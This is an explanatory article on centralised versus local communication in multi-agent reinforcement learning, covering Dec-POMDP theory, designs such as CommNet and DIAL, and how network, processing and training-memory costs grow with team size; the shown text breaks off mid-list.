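# Centralised versus local communication in multi-agent reinforcement learning: scaling costs and privacy

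## Agents, observations and messages

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Each agent observes part of the environment and chooses actions in it. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) lists autonomous driving, sensor networks, robotics and game playing as typical uses. An agent often observes too little to act well, so designers let agents send each other messages. A message is a vector of numbers that one agent computes and another receives as input. In much of the recent work, the agents learn what to put in their messages.

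Designs differ most in who sends messages to whom. In all-to-all communication, the centralised pattern, every agent receives a message from every other agent, either directly or through a hub. In local communication, an agent exchanges messages only with a few neighbours. All-to-all communication gives each agent the most information, while local communication reduces traffic. Many people hope local communication also keeps private data from travelling far.

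### A fleet of delivery robots

A company might run 100 delivery robots in one city. Each robot reads its cameras and wheel sensors ten times a second and picks an action, such as a change of speed or direction. It sees only a few dozen metres of pavement and can't see around corners. All 100 robots receive the same reward, a single number that rises when any parcel arrives and falls when any robot hits something. Each robot has a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that turns what the robot knows into an action. A learning algorithm adjusts the policies to increase the total reward over time.

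The shared reward gives the robots a common goal, but it is hard to learn from because it doesn't separate each robot's contribution. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes two agents that gather resources on a grid for a common reward. Agent A sees a resource and walks away from it just as agent B picks up another one. The reward is positive, so A's learning algorithm may reinforce the mistake. With 100 robots making deliveries all over a city, one robot's contribution is a tiny part of the total.

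Each robot's short view causes a separate difficulty called partial observability, in which no agent sees the whole state of the environment. For example, when a robot approaches a footbridge too narrow for two, its view is the same whether or not another robot has just started across from the far side. The right action differs between the two cases, but a policy that has only the camera image must treat them alike. Memory sometimes helps, for instance if the robot saw its teammate heading that way a minute ago. A message from the teammate would remove the ambiguity.

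### The formal model

Researchers usually describe such a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, every agent gets its own observation of the environment's state and picks an action without seeing what the others pick. The agents' combined actions, along with chance, determine the next state and a single reward shared by all agents. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions.

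In symbols, Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, writes the model as a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩. For the fleet, the entries are:

- I, the set of agents: the 100 robots.
- S, the set of states: every robot's position, speed, battery and load, plus the pedestrians, doors and traffic.
- Aᵢ, the actions open to robot i. One choice from each robot makes a joint action **a**.
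- T(s, **a**, s′), the probability that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, **a**), the team reward.
- Oᵢ, the observations that robot i can receive, and O, the probability of each set of observations given the actions and the new state.
- H, the horizon, or number of steps: 36,000 for a one-hour shift.
- γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.99 a reward one second away (ten steps) still counts for about 90% of its value, and a reward ten seconds away for about 37%.

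Robot i's history hᵢ is the record of its own past actions and observations. Its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that it chooses action aᵢ given that history. The team looks for the set of 100 policies with the highest expected discounted reward. Some researchers simplify by letting the policy depend only on the latest observation, but Amato warns that such "reactive" policies can be arbitrarily worse than ones that use the history.

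Decentralised control is much harder to compute than centralised control. If a single agent observes the full state, the problem can be solved in time polynomial in its size. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that with two or more agents, each with its own partial view, no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and that exact solution most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. In the proof, two agents each learn one position on a huge grid and must name a tile for it. They avoid a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to one valid tiling. Neither agent knows the other's position, so they must agree on a tiling of the whole grid beforehand. If they could exchange positions first, they would only have to find two tiles that fit each other.

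Amato calculates that a brute-force search over H steps must consider |Aᵢ| raised to the power |Oᵢ|ᴴ deterministic policies for each agent. A robot with two possible actions and two possible observations therefore has 256 policies over three steps. Over ten steps, or one second, it has 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. Learning algorithms avoid this search by improving policies from samples of experience and settling for good ones.

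*Exponential Topology-enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which each agent receives its observation, communicates, and then chooses an action with the messages as extra input. Sending a message is itself a decision, and it can have a downside. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of two robots pushing a box, which lose pushing time when they communicate.

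### Why the environment seems to change

Suppose robot 12 learns that the north side of a market square is the fastest way through. The other 99 robots are learning too, and many of them find the same route, so the north side becomes congested. Robot 12's reward falls, even though neither the square nor its own behaviour has changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem. The environment seems to change for each learner because the other learners are part of it.

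Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, put the problem in one line. If any teammate's policy changes from π to π′, then in general

P(s′ | s, aᵢ, π₁, …, π_N) ≠ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, π′₁, …, π′_N).

When its teammates change their behaviour, robot i can take the same action in the same state and get different results. Learners often train on a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they reuse. The buffer becomes unreliable because it fills with records of how the teammates used to behave.

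The same paper gives the way out. If the learner's input includes the actions of all the agents, the policies drop out of the formula:

P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N, π₁, …, π_N) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N).

A robot no longer needs to know why robot 40 turned left, only that it did. The two difficulties therefore call for different information. Teammates' observations widen a robot's view, while their actions or intentions let it predict what the rest of the fleet will do.

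### Communication in training and communication in action

A team can share information during training, while the learning algorithm is still adjusting the policies, or during execution, when the finished policies run the robots. The most common arrangement is centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), in which agents train with information about the whole team but act only on their own inputs. Amato remarks that nobody has formally defined CTDE, and includes in it any information or coordination that is used in training but missing in execution.

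The best-known device of this kind is the centralised critic, a network that scores actions during training from the observations and actions of all agents. In the fleet it would work like this. Each robot acts from its own history. The critic takes in all 100 histories and all 100 actions and estimates the reward the team can expect from there on. The algorithm corrects that estimate against the reward that arrives, then shifts each robot's policy towards the actions that scored well. Amato writes the direction of the shift for robot i, whose policy has the adjustable parameters ψᵢ, as

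∇J = E[ Q(**h**, **a**) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ].

The critic's score Q depends on the histories **h** and actions **a** of all agents, while agent i's policy πᵢ depends only on its own history hᵢ. The survey *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that engineers can therefore remove the critic after training and leave each agent to act by itself.

In classical CTDE, agents exchange no messages during execution. Many communication methods keep the central training but let agents send messages while they act, so an agent's "own inputs" include whatever its teammates have sent. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) describes central training as a kind of implicit communication, since every agent's observation goes to one place.

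Whether that implicit communication matters depends on where the training happens. In a simulator it uses no radio traffic and exposes no real customer, and Lowe and colleagues thought the requirement "not a particularly restrictive assumption" there. But if a fleet goes on learning in the street, the critic needs real records from 100 robots, so their data can be pooled in training even if they send no messages in execution. Shaik, Wang and Smereka (2026), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*, argue that bandwidth, latency or privacy may rule this out in large systems. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) also warns that central training might be infeasible where privacy is critical.

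### Links, hops and diameter

Five robots are enough to draw. Call them A, B, C, D and E, and stand them along a street so that each has radio contact only with the robots next to it:

A – B – C – D – E

This drawing is a communication graph. Its nodes are the agents, and each link lets one agent send to another. Two-way communication takes two links, so the street has eight. A hop is the passage of information along one link. The diameter is the largest number of hops needed to get from one agent to another, which here is four, from A to E. The budget K is the number of other agents each agent may send to in one time step. On the street K is 2, though A and E each send to only one agent.

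| Pattern among five robots | Budget K | One-way links | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, both directions | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Circle, one direction | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Circle, both directions | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Everyone to everyone | 4 | 20 | 1 |

Joining A to E turns the street into a circle, which adds two links and halves the diameter. Connecting every pair of agents reduces the diameter to 1 but takes 20 links, or 9,900 for the full fleet. Li and colleagues treat the choice of graph as a trade-off between the number of links and the diameter, since having fewer links lowers the overhead but a smaller diameter spreads information faster.

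If all five robots send to a central server and it replies to each of them, every robot sends one message and receives information from the whole team, so this is still all-to-all communication. Zhu and colleagues call such a server a proxy, a participant that handles messages but does not act in the environment. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues think a proxy used during execution may suit a warehouse but not a fleet of drones, because it needs perfect contact with every agent.

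Real graphs also change as the robots move. If C's radio fails, A and B can no longer reach D and E, even by relaying messages. Shaik and colleagues therefore have to assume a connected graph, one with a path between any two agents.

### Local links are not local information

A robot that talks only to its neighbours can still learn about more distant robots when the robots pass on what they hear. In a chain of robots from A to E, B can include A's observation in its message to C, C can do the same for D, and after four hops E's input depends on what A saw.

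In the LOCAL model of computer networks, nodes exchange messages of any size in rounds. *Almost Global Problems in the LOCAL Model* (2018) explains that after t rounds, a node can gather all the information within t hops of it and none from further away. After as many rounds as the network's diameter, every node can have all the information in the network.

Robot designers use this deliberately. Tolstaya, Paulos and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Decentralized Controllers for Robot Swarms with Graph Neural Networks*, trained controllers for simulated flocks of 100 robots that use data from distant teammates, "using only local communication interchanges". Each hop takes one time step, so information from k hops away is k steps old. At ten steps a second, E would learn what A saw after 0.4 seconds. If the whole fleet stood in single file, the end-to-end delay would be 9.9 seconds, far too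 long for avoiding a collision but perhaps short enough for reporting a closed road. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, lists this delay as the main drawback of sparse graphs, alongside each agent's narrower view.

Shaik and colleagues avoid the lag by running several rounds of exchange within each time step, up to as many rounds as there are agents. Their stated aim is for each agent to infer the global state while communicating only with its neighbours. For the fleet, this would mean up to 100 rounds in a tenth of a second, or one millisecond per round.

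Relayed data usually arrive as a mixture. Tolstaya's robots forward an aggregate of their neighbours' data rather than a list, so E would receive a mixture that includes A's data. It is hard to determine how much of A's data someone could recover from the mixture, and a short radio range does not settle the question. To keep information local, a designer has to limit the relaying as well as the links, for example by letting each robot send only its own observation. C then receives the observations of B and D, and A's data go no further than B.

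Researchers who agree on all these definitions still disagree about how many resources communication uses, and so at what team size all-to-all exchange becomes impractical. They also disagree about how much performance a team loses when its agents receive less information. On privacy, they disagree about whether sending less protects private data or whether protection requires something stronger, such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any single record can affect what others receive.

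## The case for letting every agent hear every other

If the two robots at the narrow footbridge exchanged camera readings before moving, both would know the same facts, and a rule as simple as "lower number goes first" would decide who crosses first. People who favour all-to-all communication think many coordination problems are like this one. They argue that if every agent knows everything that any agent has seen, the team can do whatever a single planner with all the cameras could do.

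### Pooled observations turn the team into one agent

A proof supports this argument. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) extends the Dec-POMDP with a set of messages for each agent and a cost for sending them, which is subtracted from the team's reward.

Pynadath and Tambe prove that if messages are free and one message can hold a whole observation, no way of communicating beats sending everything at every step. In a rival scheme, for example, robot 12 might stay silent unless it sees a blocked street, and then send only the word "blocked". Under full disclosure, robot 40 has robot 12's entire camera reading, so it can work out whether robot 12 would have sent the word and act exactly as it would have under the rival scheme. The team can therefore earn at least as much with full disclosure. The same argument applies to any scheme in which robots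 stay silent, send summaries or lie.

When every agent has all the observations, the team can be treated as a single agent that observes the list of everyone's observations and chooses the list of everyone's actions. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the one-agent version of the Dec-POMDP. Each agent can run a copy of the same plan, take its own action from the list, and rely on the others to do likewise.

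A POMDP is hard to solve, but much easier than a Dec-POMDP. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the Dec-POMDP with two or more agents is NEXP-complete when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. This means it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The finite-horizon POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the problem's size. In the worst case, exact methods take exponential time for the POMDP and doubly exponential time for the Dec-POMDP. If the exponential method needs 2⁵ = 32 steps on some small problem, the doubly exponential one needs 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

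Pynadath and Tambe work out the class for each combination of message cost and team knowledge, always over a finite horizon:

| Messages | Pooled observations reveal the exact state | Pooled observations leave some doubt |
|---|---|---|
| None | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Allowed, possibly at a cost | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Free | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Communication makes the problem easier only if messages carry no penalty. Otherwise the agents have to work out when silence is better, and their knowledge diverges whenever they stop communicating. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, studied several easier classes of problem, such as those in which the agents' movements don't affect each other, and found that adding communication left the worst-case complexity of each class unchanged.

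The theorem requires more than free communication. Messages must arrive instantly and without errors, between the observation and the action. Every agent must remember everything it has seen and heard. All agents must share the same reward, and all must know the same model of the world, know that the others know it, and so on. A delivery fleet on a city's mobile network meets the shared-reward condition and perhaps the common-model condition. Pynadath and Tambe accept that perfectly free communication is rare. They argue that spending on communication can still be worthwhile, because sharing everything simplifies planning wherever it remains the best policy.

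Even with pooling, the number of joint actions still grows exponentially with the number of agents. Complexity classes measure time against the size of the written-out problem, which includes a list of every joint action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the figures for agents with five actions each: 25 joint actions for two agents, 9,765,625 for ten and about 9.5 × 10¹³ for twenty. For 100 robots it is about 8 × 10⁶⁹. Even the P-complete case is then infeasible if the planner has to go through the list. Garrido-Merchán nevertheless treats the theory as a formal justification for designs that create common knowledge through messages, since a channel that makes all observations public removes the extra complexity of decentralisation.

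In *Coordination and Communication in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Schroeder de Witt (2021) writes that a single joint policy can represent any behaviour but scales poorly with the number of agents, while independent learners scale well but can represent fewer behaviours. A workable method has to pool the agents' information without enumerating their joint actions.

### CommNet: broadcast and average

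Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, did this with a network they named CommNet. Every agent runs a copy of the same neural network. The network turns the agent's observation into a hidden state, which is a vector of numbers, and the agent broadcasts that vector. With N agents, agent i receives the average of what the others sent:

cᵢ = (1/(N − 1)) Σ hⱼ, summing over all agents j other than i.

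Each agent then computes a new hidden state h′ᵢ = f(hᵢ, cᵢ) from its old hidden state hᵢ and the average cᵢ, where f is a small network shared by all agents. The agents can repeat the exchange before acting, and several of the experiments used two rounds. A final layer turns the last hidden state into a probability for each action.

Take three agents whose hidden states have two numbers each, and let f simply add half of the average to the agent's own state. (A trained f is more complicated, but the flow of information is the same.)

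| Agent | Hidden state h | Average received c | New hidden state h′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (2, 3) | (3, 1.5) |
| B | (0, 4) | (3, 1) | (1.5, 4.5) |
| C | (4, 2) | (1, 2) | (4.5, 3) |

A receives the average of B's and C's hidden states, ((0, 4) + (4, 2)) / 2 = (2, 3). In a second round A would receive the average of their new states, (3, 3.75), which depends partly on A's own first message. If a fourth agent joins with hidden state (5, 0), A's first average becomes (9, 6) / 3 = (3, 2). This still has two numbers, so the same f accepts it without any change to the network. The order of the agents doesn't matter, because a sum is the same in any order.

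Sukhbaatar and colleagues first tried CommNet on a game that agents can't play well without communicating. Five agents, drawn at random from a pool of 500, must each pull a different one of five levers, and each sees only its own identity number. Agents that couldn't communicate pulled 59% of the levers on average, fewer than the 67% expected from random pulling. CommNet reached 94% with reinforcement learning and 99% when trained on the correct answers.

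A second test put up to ten cars at a road junction. Each car saw only the 3 × 3 block of grid cells around it, and a run counted as a failure if any two cars collided within 40 steps. With the simplest type of network, cars without communication failed in 20.6% of runs and CommNet cars in 2.2%. Even when they saw nothing outside themselves, CommNet cars still succeeded in about 90% of runs, so the broadcast was supplying information they could not see.

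### DIAL and BiCNet

CommNet agents send real numbers during both training and execution. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) studies a stricter case, where agents may send only discrete symbols during execution. Agents struggle to invent a code for such a channel by trial and error, because a useful message earns a reward only if the receiver already interprets it correctly. Otherwise, the sender's learning algorithm discourages the message.

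Foerster and colleagues' remedy is differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL). During training, the sender's output feeds directly into the receiver's network as real numbers. When the receiver misjudges how good an action is, the algorithm traces the error back through the receiver's network and the channel into the sender's network. The sender learns which direction of change in each number of its message would have reduced the receiver's error. In RIAL, the trial-and-error method they tested alongside DIAL, the sender learns only how the message it picked turned out.

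The agents still have to end up with symbols. So the channel treats a message value m differently in the two phases:

- In training it adds random noise with standard deviation σ to m, then squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
- In execution it sends 1 if m is above zero and 0 otherwise.

Foerster and colleagues set the noise level σ to 2 and found that setting essential for good performance. Noise of that size flips the sign of m = 0.2 about 46% of the time, but the sign of m = 5 only about 0.6% of the time. A sender can therefore communicate reliably only with values far from zero, which also lose the least when they are rounded to a bit during execution. DIAL depends on central training because errors must pass from one agent's network to another's.

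BiCNet, another early design, joins the agents' networks with a bidirectional LSTM, a network with memory that reads a sequence from both ends. Agent 3 gets a summary of agents 1 and 2 from one pass and of agents 4 onwards from the other. Zhu and colleagues class BiCNet with CommNet and DIAL as full communication, but *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) counts it as a way of learning to cooperate, since its agents never explicitly share a message. BiCNet has to put the agents in some order, although a team's messages have none. Vanneste, Somers and colleagues (2023), in *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication*, consider recurrent networks less suitable for incoming messages for that reason.

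These designs are fairly easy to train because no agent has to choose whom to address or when to speak. Such choices are yes-or-no, so a learning algorithm can't adjust them gradually. It has to try both options and compare the rewards, which is slow and noisy. With a broadcast, a smooth function connects every agent's observation to every agent's action, and ordinary backpropagation can adjust all of it at once. CommNet also averages the messages, which allows the team to change size, even in the middle of a run.

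### Fully centralised policies in 2025

Most later research kept execution decentralised because researchers worried that a central policy would grow too large. *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Bollig and colleagues, 2025) returns to a central policy and argues that this worry is exaggerated, since many standard benchmarks have fewer than five agents. Its motivating example is a warehouse robot that can't choose well between two shelves without knowing where the other robot is.

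Their policy network takes in all the observations at once and returns action scores for every agent. Each layer computes, for agent i with input xᵢ,

outputᵢ = v(xᵢ) + tanh(w(mean of x₁, …, x_N)),

where v and w are single-layer networks that serve all agents. The first term uses only the agent's own input. The second is the same for everyone and carries the pooled information, much as in CommNet, though here the mean includes the agent itself. The tanh function keeps that term between −1 and 1, which encourages the network to rely more on each agent's own observation. If two agents swap places in the input, their outputs swap too, and this is what "permutation equivariant" means. Because the network scores each agent's actions separately, its output grows in proportion to the team and not exponentially.

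An equivariant central network stays small as the team grows. On the Spread task, in which agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding, it grew from 11,650 to 13,190 parameters when the team doubled from four agents to eight, while an ordinary central network grew from 10,900 to 23,720. The equivariant network also scored higher throughout.

Xu and colleagues then replaced only the policy network in existing methods with decentralised execution, keeping the original central training. The table gives results for two of them, QMIX and QPLEX, which learn separate action scores for each agent and combine them during training. The battles are from the video game StarCraft II, with one agent per unit, and their results are win rates in per cent. In the warehouse task, robots earn a reward of 1 for each requested shelf they deliver.

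| Task | QMIX | QMIX, pooled | QPLEX | QPLEX, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle, 6 units against 8 | 42.81 | 61.25 | 0.00 | 57.50 |
| Battle in a narrow corridor | 93.12 | 98.12 | 82.50 | 96.25 |
| Battle, 27 units against 30 | 99.38 | 97.81 | 99.38 | 97.50 |
| Warehouse, tiny map, 4 robots | 21.52 | 27.41 | 23.20 | 44.57 |
| Warehouse, small map, 4 robots | 3.64 | 5.92 | 3.84 | 16.45 |

The score of 44.57 on the tiny warehouse map is a large improvement on the best previously reported score, 27.85. Training on the StarCraft maps took 6.56% to 21.54% longer than with the original methods. On the largest team, 27 units, pooling did not improve the final win rate, but the original methods were already close to 100%.

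The comparison favours pooling because the original agents exchange nothing while they act. It therefore can't show how much of the gain a team would get by hearing only two or three neighbours. On Spread, the researchers also removed teammates from each agent's view, which makes shared information more valuable. They acknowledge that central execution needs more bandwidth and tighter synchronisation, and that mainstream benchmarks under-represent both.

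### Whether more information can hurt

Pynadath and Tambe's proof depends on robot 40 being able to ignore whatever it doesn't need. A perfect optimiser can do this, so extra information doesn't harm it. But a learning algorithm has to work out from a limited number of trials which parts of its input matter, and each irrelevant number gives it another chance to learn a coincidental pattern.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also found this. Alongside CommNet they trained a fully connected network, which receives every agent's hidden state side by side and can combine them in any way. In a simulated battle of five against five, using the simplest type of network, agents without communication won 34.2% of games and the fully connected network won 17.7%. With a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, the figures were 37.3% and 2.9%. CommNet had access to the same observations and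 won about 44% in both cases. At the road junction, the fully connected network did better than no communication with two of the three network types and worse with the other. The benefit of pooling therefore depends heavily on how the network is built, which also fits Xu and colleagues' result on Spread.

CommNet's agents seem to have learned to limit what they broadcast. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues examined the messages at the junction, many were close to zero even where the hidden state behind them was not. They suggest that broadcasting may be the cause: "if everyone talks at the same time, no-one can understand." On a harder map with four connected junctions and up to 20 cars, they tried a version in which each car averaged only the messages from cars within range. It failed in 21.1% of runs, against 22.5% for the full broadcast and 26.9% for no communication. The difference between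 local and full broadcast is well within the variation between runs, so hearing the distant cars brought no visible benefit.

Averaging also hides which agent sent which message. In the three-agent example, A received (2, 3), the average of B's (0, 4) and C's (4, 2). It would have received the same average if B and C had swapped messages, or if both had sent (2, 3). Zhu and colleagues observe that CommNet's mean may treat all senders as equals, so a message from a robot about to collide with A could get no more weight than one from a robot on the far side of the city. Agents can keep the messages separate by placing them side by side, but then the input grows with the team and the design loses its main convenience, a fixed input size.

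Averaging messages does less harm if the agents can learn a code in which different combinations of messages have different averages. Vanneste and colleagues tested this with a game in which the computer picks two labels from a list and gives each agent one of the two at random. Each agent must then say how many of the others have the same label as it does. With three agents, eight possible labels and messages of four numbers, the agents solved the game using only two of the four numbers. They placed the eight labels along a curve so that almost every pair had a different midpoint. The exception was that two copies of label 0 had almost the same average as labels 6 and 7, only 0.05 apart. An agent holding label 6 should answer "none" in the first case and "one" in the second.

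With three labels, the share of correct answers fell from 100% for three agents to 93% for eight, 56% for 16 and 38% for 24. Without communication, it was 38% for three agents and 6.5% for 24, so the messages still helped a lot. Averaging the messages did not have to lose any information in this game. If every agent sent a 1 in the position of its own label and 0 elsewhere, the mean would contain the exact proportion of each label, and the receiver would only need to multiply by the number of senders to get the counts. Messages had 16 numbers, which is plenty for three labels. The larger teams therefore failed to learn a good enough way to communicate. Vanneste and colleagues attribute this to the growing number of possible answers. One more matching teammate also moves the average less in a larger team, by 1/2 with two senders and by 1/23 with 23.

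They expected attention, which lets a receiver weight some messages more than others, to do better than a plain mean. It did no better at any size, and with 24 agents it scored 36%. This was a one-step game in which every message mattered equally, so attention had little to filter out. It might help more in a city where most robots are irrelevant to the receiver.

In these experiments, the CommNet cars, the central warehouse policy and the guessing game all had an instant, reliable channel with no penalty for sending messages, as the theorem requires. A fleet of 100 robots on a real radio network would not have such a channel.

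## How the cost of all-to-all communication grows

On a real network, all-to-all communication takes up more capacity as the team grows, and each agent has more messages to process. Training also needs more memory and computing time, because one machine usually simulates the whole team. Cutting links reduces all of these demands, but the designer then has to find out which links to keep, which also gets harder in larger teams.

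### Messages on the network

In a team of N agents, each agent sends messages to the N − 1 others, so all-to-all communication has N(N − 1) links. A team ten times as large has roughly a hundred times as many links.

Suppose each delivery robot's message has 64 numbers of 32 bits each, or 2,048 bits. This is an ordinary size. Li and colleagues use network layers 64 numbers wide, and *SCoUT* (Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues, 2026) uses messages of 96 numbers. At ten steps a second, each link carries 20,480 bits per second.

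| Agents | Links | Separate message on every link | One radio broadcast per agent | Messages each agent reads per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 1.8 Mbit/s | 0.2 Mbit/s | 9 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 203 Mbit/s | 2.0 Mbit/s | 99 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 20,460 Mbit/s | 20.5 Mbit/s | 999 |

The two bandwidth columns differ so much because every radio receiver in range picks up every transmission and ignores the ones addressed to others. As *Prioritized Planning Algorithms for Trajectory Coordination of Multiple Mobile Robots* (2014) points out, one broadcast to the whole team uses the same channel capacity as one message to a single robot.

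Researchers who call the overhead of all-to-all communication quadratic are counting links between agents. Li and colleagues explicitly assume that every transmission adds the same overhead, so the total is proportional to the number of links. This holds for a mobile network that delivers a separate copy to each recipient, but not for 100 robots in one warehouse, all within range of each other's radios. One broadcast reaches every other robot, so the team needs only 100 transmissions per step, and that number grows in proportion to the size of the team.

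The count changes again if messages go through a central server. In CommNet, each agent needs only the average of the other agents' messages, so a server could add up the 100 vectors and broadcast the sum, and each robot could then subtract its own vector and divide by 99. This takes 101 transmissions per step. If the robots need the messages separately, the server has to pass on all 100 vectors, which brings the total to 200 transmissions with broadcasting and 10,000 without it.

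Broadcasting requires more transmissions when the robots are too far apart to reach each other directly. Suppose 100 robots stand in a line with a server at one end, and each robot can reach only the next one. The nearest robot's message takes one transmission to reach the server, the next robot's takes two, and so on. Collecting every message takes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 transmissions per step, so the number of transmissions grows quadratically with the number of robots, even though radio is a broadcast medium.

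Relaying between neighbours can require as much communication. If the fleet ran all 100 rounds of Shaik and colleagues' exchange, it would make 100 broadcasts in each round, or 10,000 per step, slightly more than the 9,900 links of all-to-all communication. Robots in distant parts of the city can transmit at the same time without interfering, but how much communication local links save depends on the number of relaying rounds.

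### Collisions and delay

The 2 Mbit/s figure counts only the contents of the messages. The fleet makes 1,000 transmissions a second. On a channel that carries 6 Mbit/s, the contents alone would take up about a third of the channel's time, and with 300 robots they would take up all of it.

Each message also carries overhead, and the robots have to share the channel. Gielis, Shankar and Prorok (2022), in *A Critical Review of Communications in Multi-Robot Systems*, therefore argue that bandwidth alone is a poor measure of what a robot team needs. They write that in highly connected networks with no central scheduler, many protocols never get close to their rated bandwidth because contention for the channel uses up most of the capacity.

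Wifi devices try to avoid collisions between transmissions by listening first and waiting if the channel is busy. This works well with a few devices, but as more robots join, they wait longer and their transmissions collide more often. Gielis and colleagues note that the method doesn't limit how long a message can be delayed, and that the share of messages delivered falls as the number of robots rises. Some long-range, low-power radios transmit without listening first, and these scale even worse.

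A mobile network avoids much of the contention because a central scheduler tells each device when to transmit. But messages between two robots must then travel through the network's infrastructure. Gielis and colleagues put the access delay of 4G at around 50 milliseconds, half of a delivery robot's 100-millisecond step. Newer standards offer more transmission slots and lower delays, though in 2022 Gielis and colleagues expected very dense networks without a scheduler to run into the same limits.

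Delays and losses matter more in all-to-all communication because each robot waits for more messages. Suppose each message arrives in time with probability 0.99, independently of the others. In a team of ten, a robot receives all nine messages in 91% of steps. In a team of 100, it receives all 99 in only 37% of steps. In a team of 1,000, it receives all 999 about once in 23,000 steps, or roughly every 38 minutes at ten steps per second. A large team therefore acts on incomplete information nearly all the time, even on a good network, which violates the assumption that makes full disclosure optimal in Pynadath and Tambe's proof.

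### Reading what arrives

Broadcasting cuts the number of transmissions, but each robot still has to process 99 messages. If it only averages them, it does about 6,300 additions per step, a negligible load for a modern processor.

Attention costs a little more. Agent i computes a query vector qᵢ from its own hidden state, and each sender j supplies a key vector kⱼ. The score

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

measures how relevant j's message is to i, where d is the length of the vectors. Agent i then converts its scores into weights that sum to 1 and takes the weighted average of the messages. With d = 64, the 99 scores take about 6,300 multiplications. The work of each agent grows in proportion to the team, and 1,000 agents would still be manageable. During execution, then, the main cost for robots that exchange short vectors is the radio traffic.

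For agents that exchange text, reading is a much larger part of the overhead. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained swarms of language models with multi-agent reinforcement learning. The agents are copies of one model, share a team reward, and decide for themselves when to message each other. The paper describes the same growth as in the fleet. If every agent broadcasts once, the swarm has N(N − 1) deliveries, N − 1 to each agent. Those messages take up space in the agent's context, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once, and leave less room for its own reasoning and its record of the task. Meanwhile, the amount of text it may generate stays fixed.

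In one task, each agent gets a private number and the swarm must produce the full sorted list. Swarms trained with four agents solved 93% of four-agent problems, but every method tested performed poorly with 16 agents. If each agent broadcasts once to all the others, the swarm makes 12 deliveries with four agents and 240 with 16.

The larger swarms probably did not fail because of the amount of text, since a message in this task needs to hold little more than one number. Jha and colleagues explain the failures by the need for every transfer to succeed. If each transfer (sending, reading and correctly recording a number) succeeds with probability q, a given agent in a swarm of N collects all the numbers with probability qᴺ⁻¹. At q = 0.95 that is 86% for four agents and 46% for 16. The agents also have to notice who has not reported yet, and the number of possible combinations of senders in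 an agent's inbox rises from 8 to 32,768 between these two sizes. Context space would matter more for longer messages, such as reports on a search, but the experiments do not isolate this effect.

### Memory and computing time in training

During training, one machine usually runs all the agents, so it computes all N² attention scores at every step and keeps them in memory to trace errors back through them. For a batch of 32 runs of 200 steps each, the scores take up 256 megabytes with 100 agents and 25.6 gigabytes with 1,000 agents, which is more memory than most graphics processors have. A network that builds a 64-number vector for each pair of agents, rather than one score, needs 64 times as much memory, or about 16 gigabytes for 100 agents.

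*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) identifies this growth as the limitation of the Multi-Agent Transformer, a leading method that applies attention to the whole team. It replaces attention with Mamba, a type of network that reads its inputs in sequence and keeps a fixed-size summary of them. The new version matched the original's performance on several standard benchmarks and scaled better to large teams.

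*Sable* (Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar change using a mechanism called retention. It handles more than 1,000 agents, and its memory use grows only linearly with their number. The first version of the paper (2024) reports memory use similar to that of a method whose agents learn independently. Quadratic memory use is therefore a property of attention, and a designer can avoid it while still using a central model of the whole team.

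Centralised critics have a similar problem. In MADDPG, Lowe and colleagues' method, each agent has its own centralised critic. Jensen and Goppelsroeder (2026) work out the cost in *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic*. Suppose an observation has o numbers, an action has a numbers, and each of the critic's layers is h units wide.

1. One critic's input has N(o + a) numbers.
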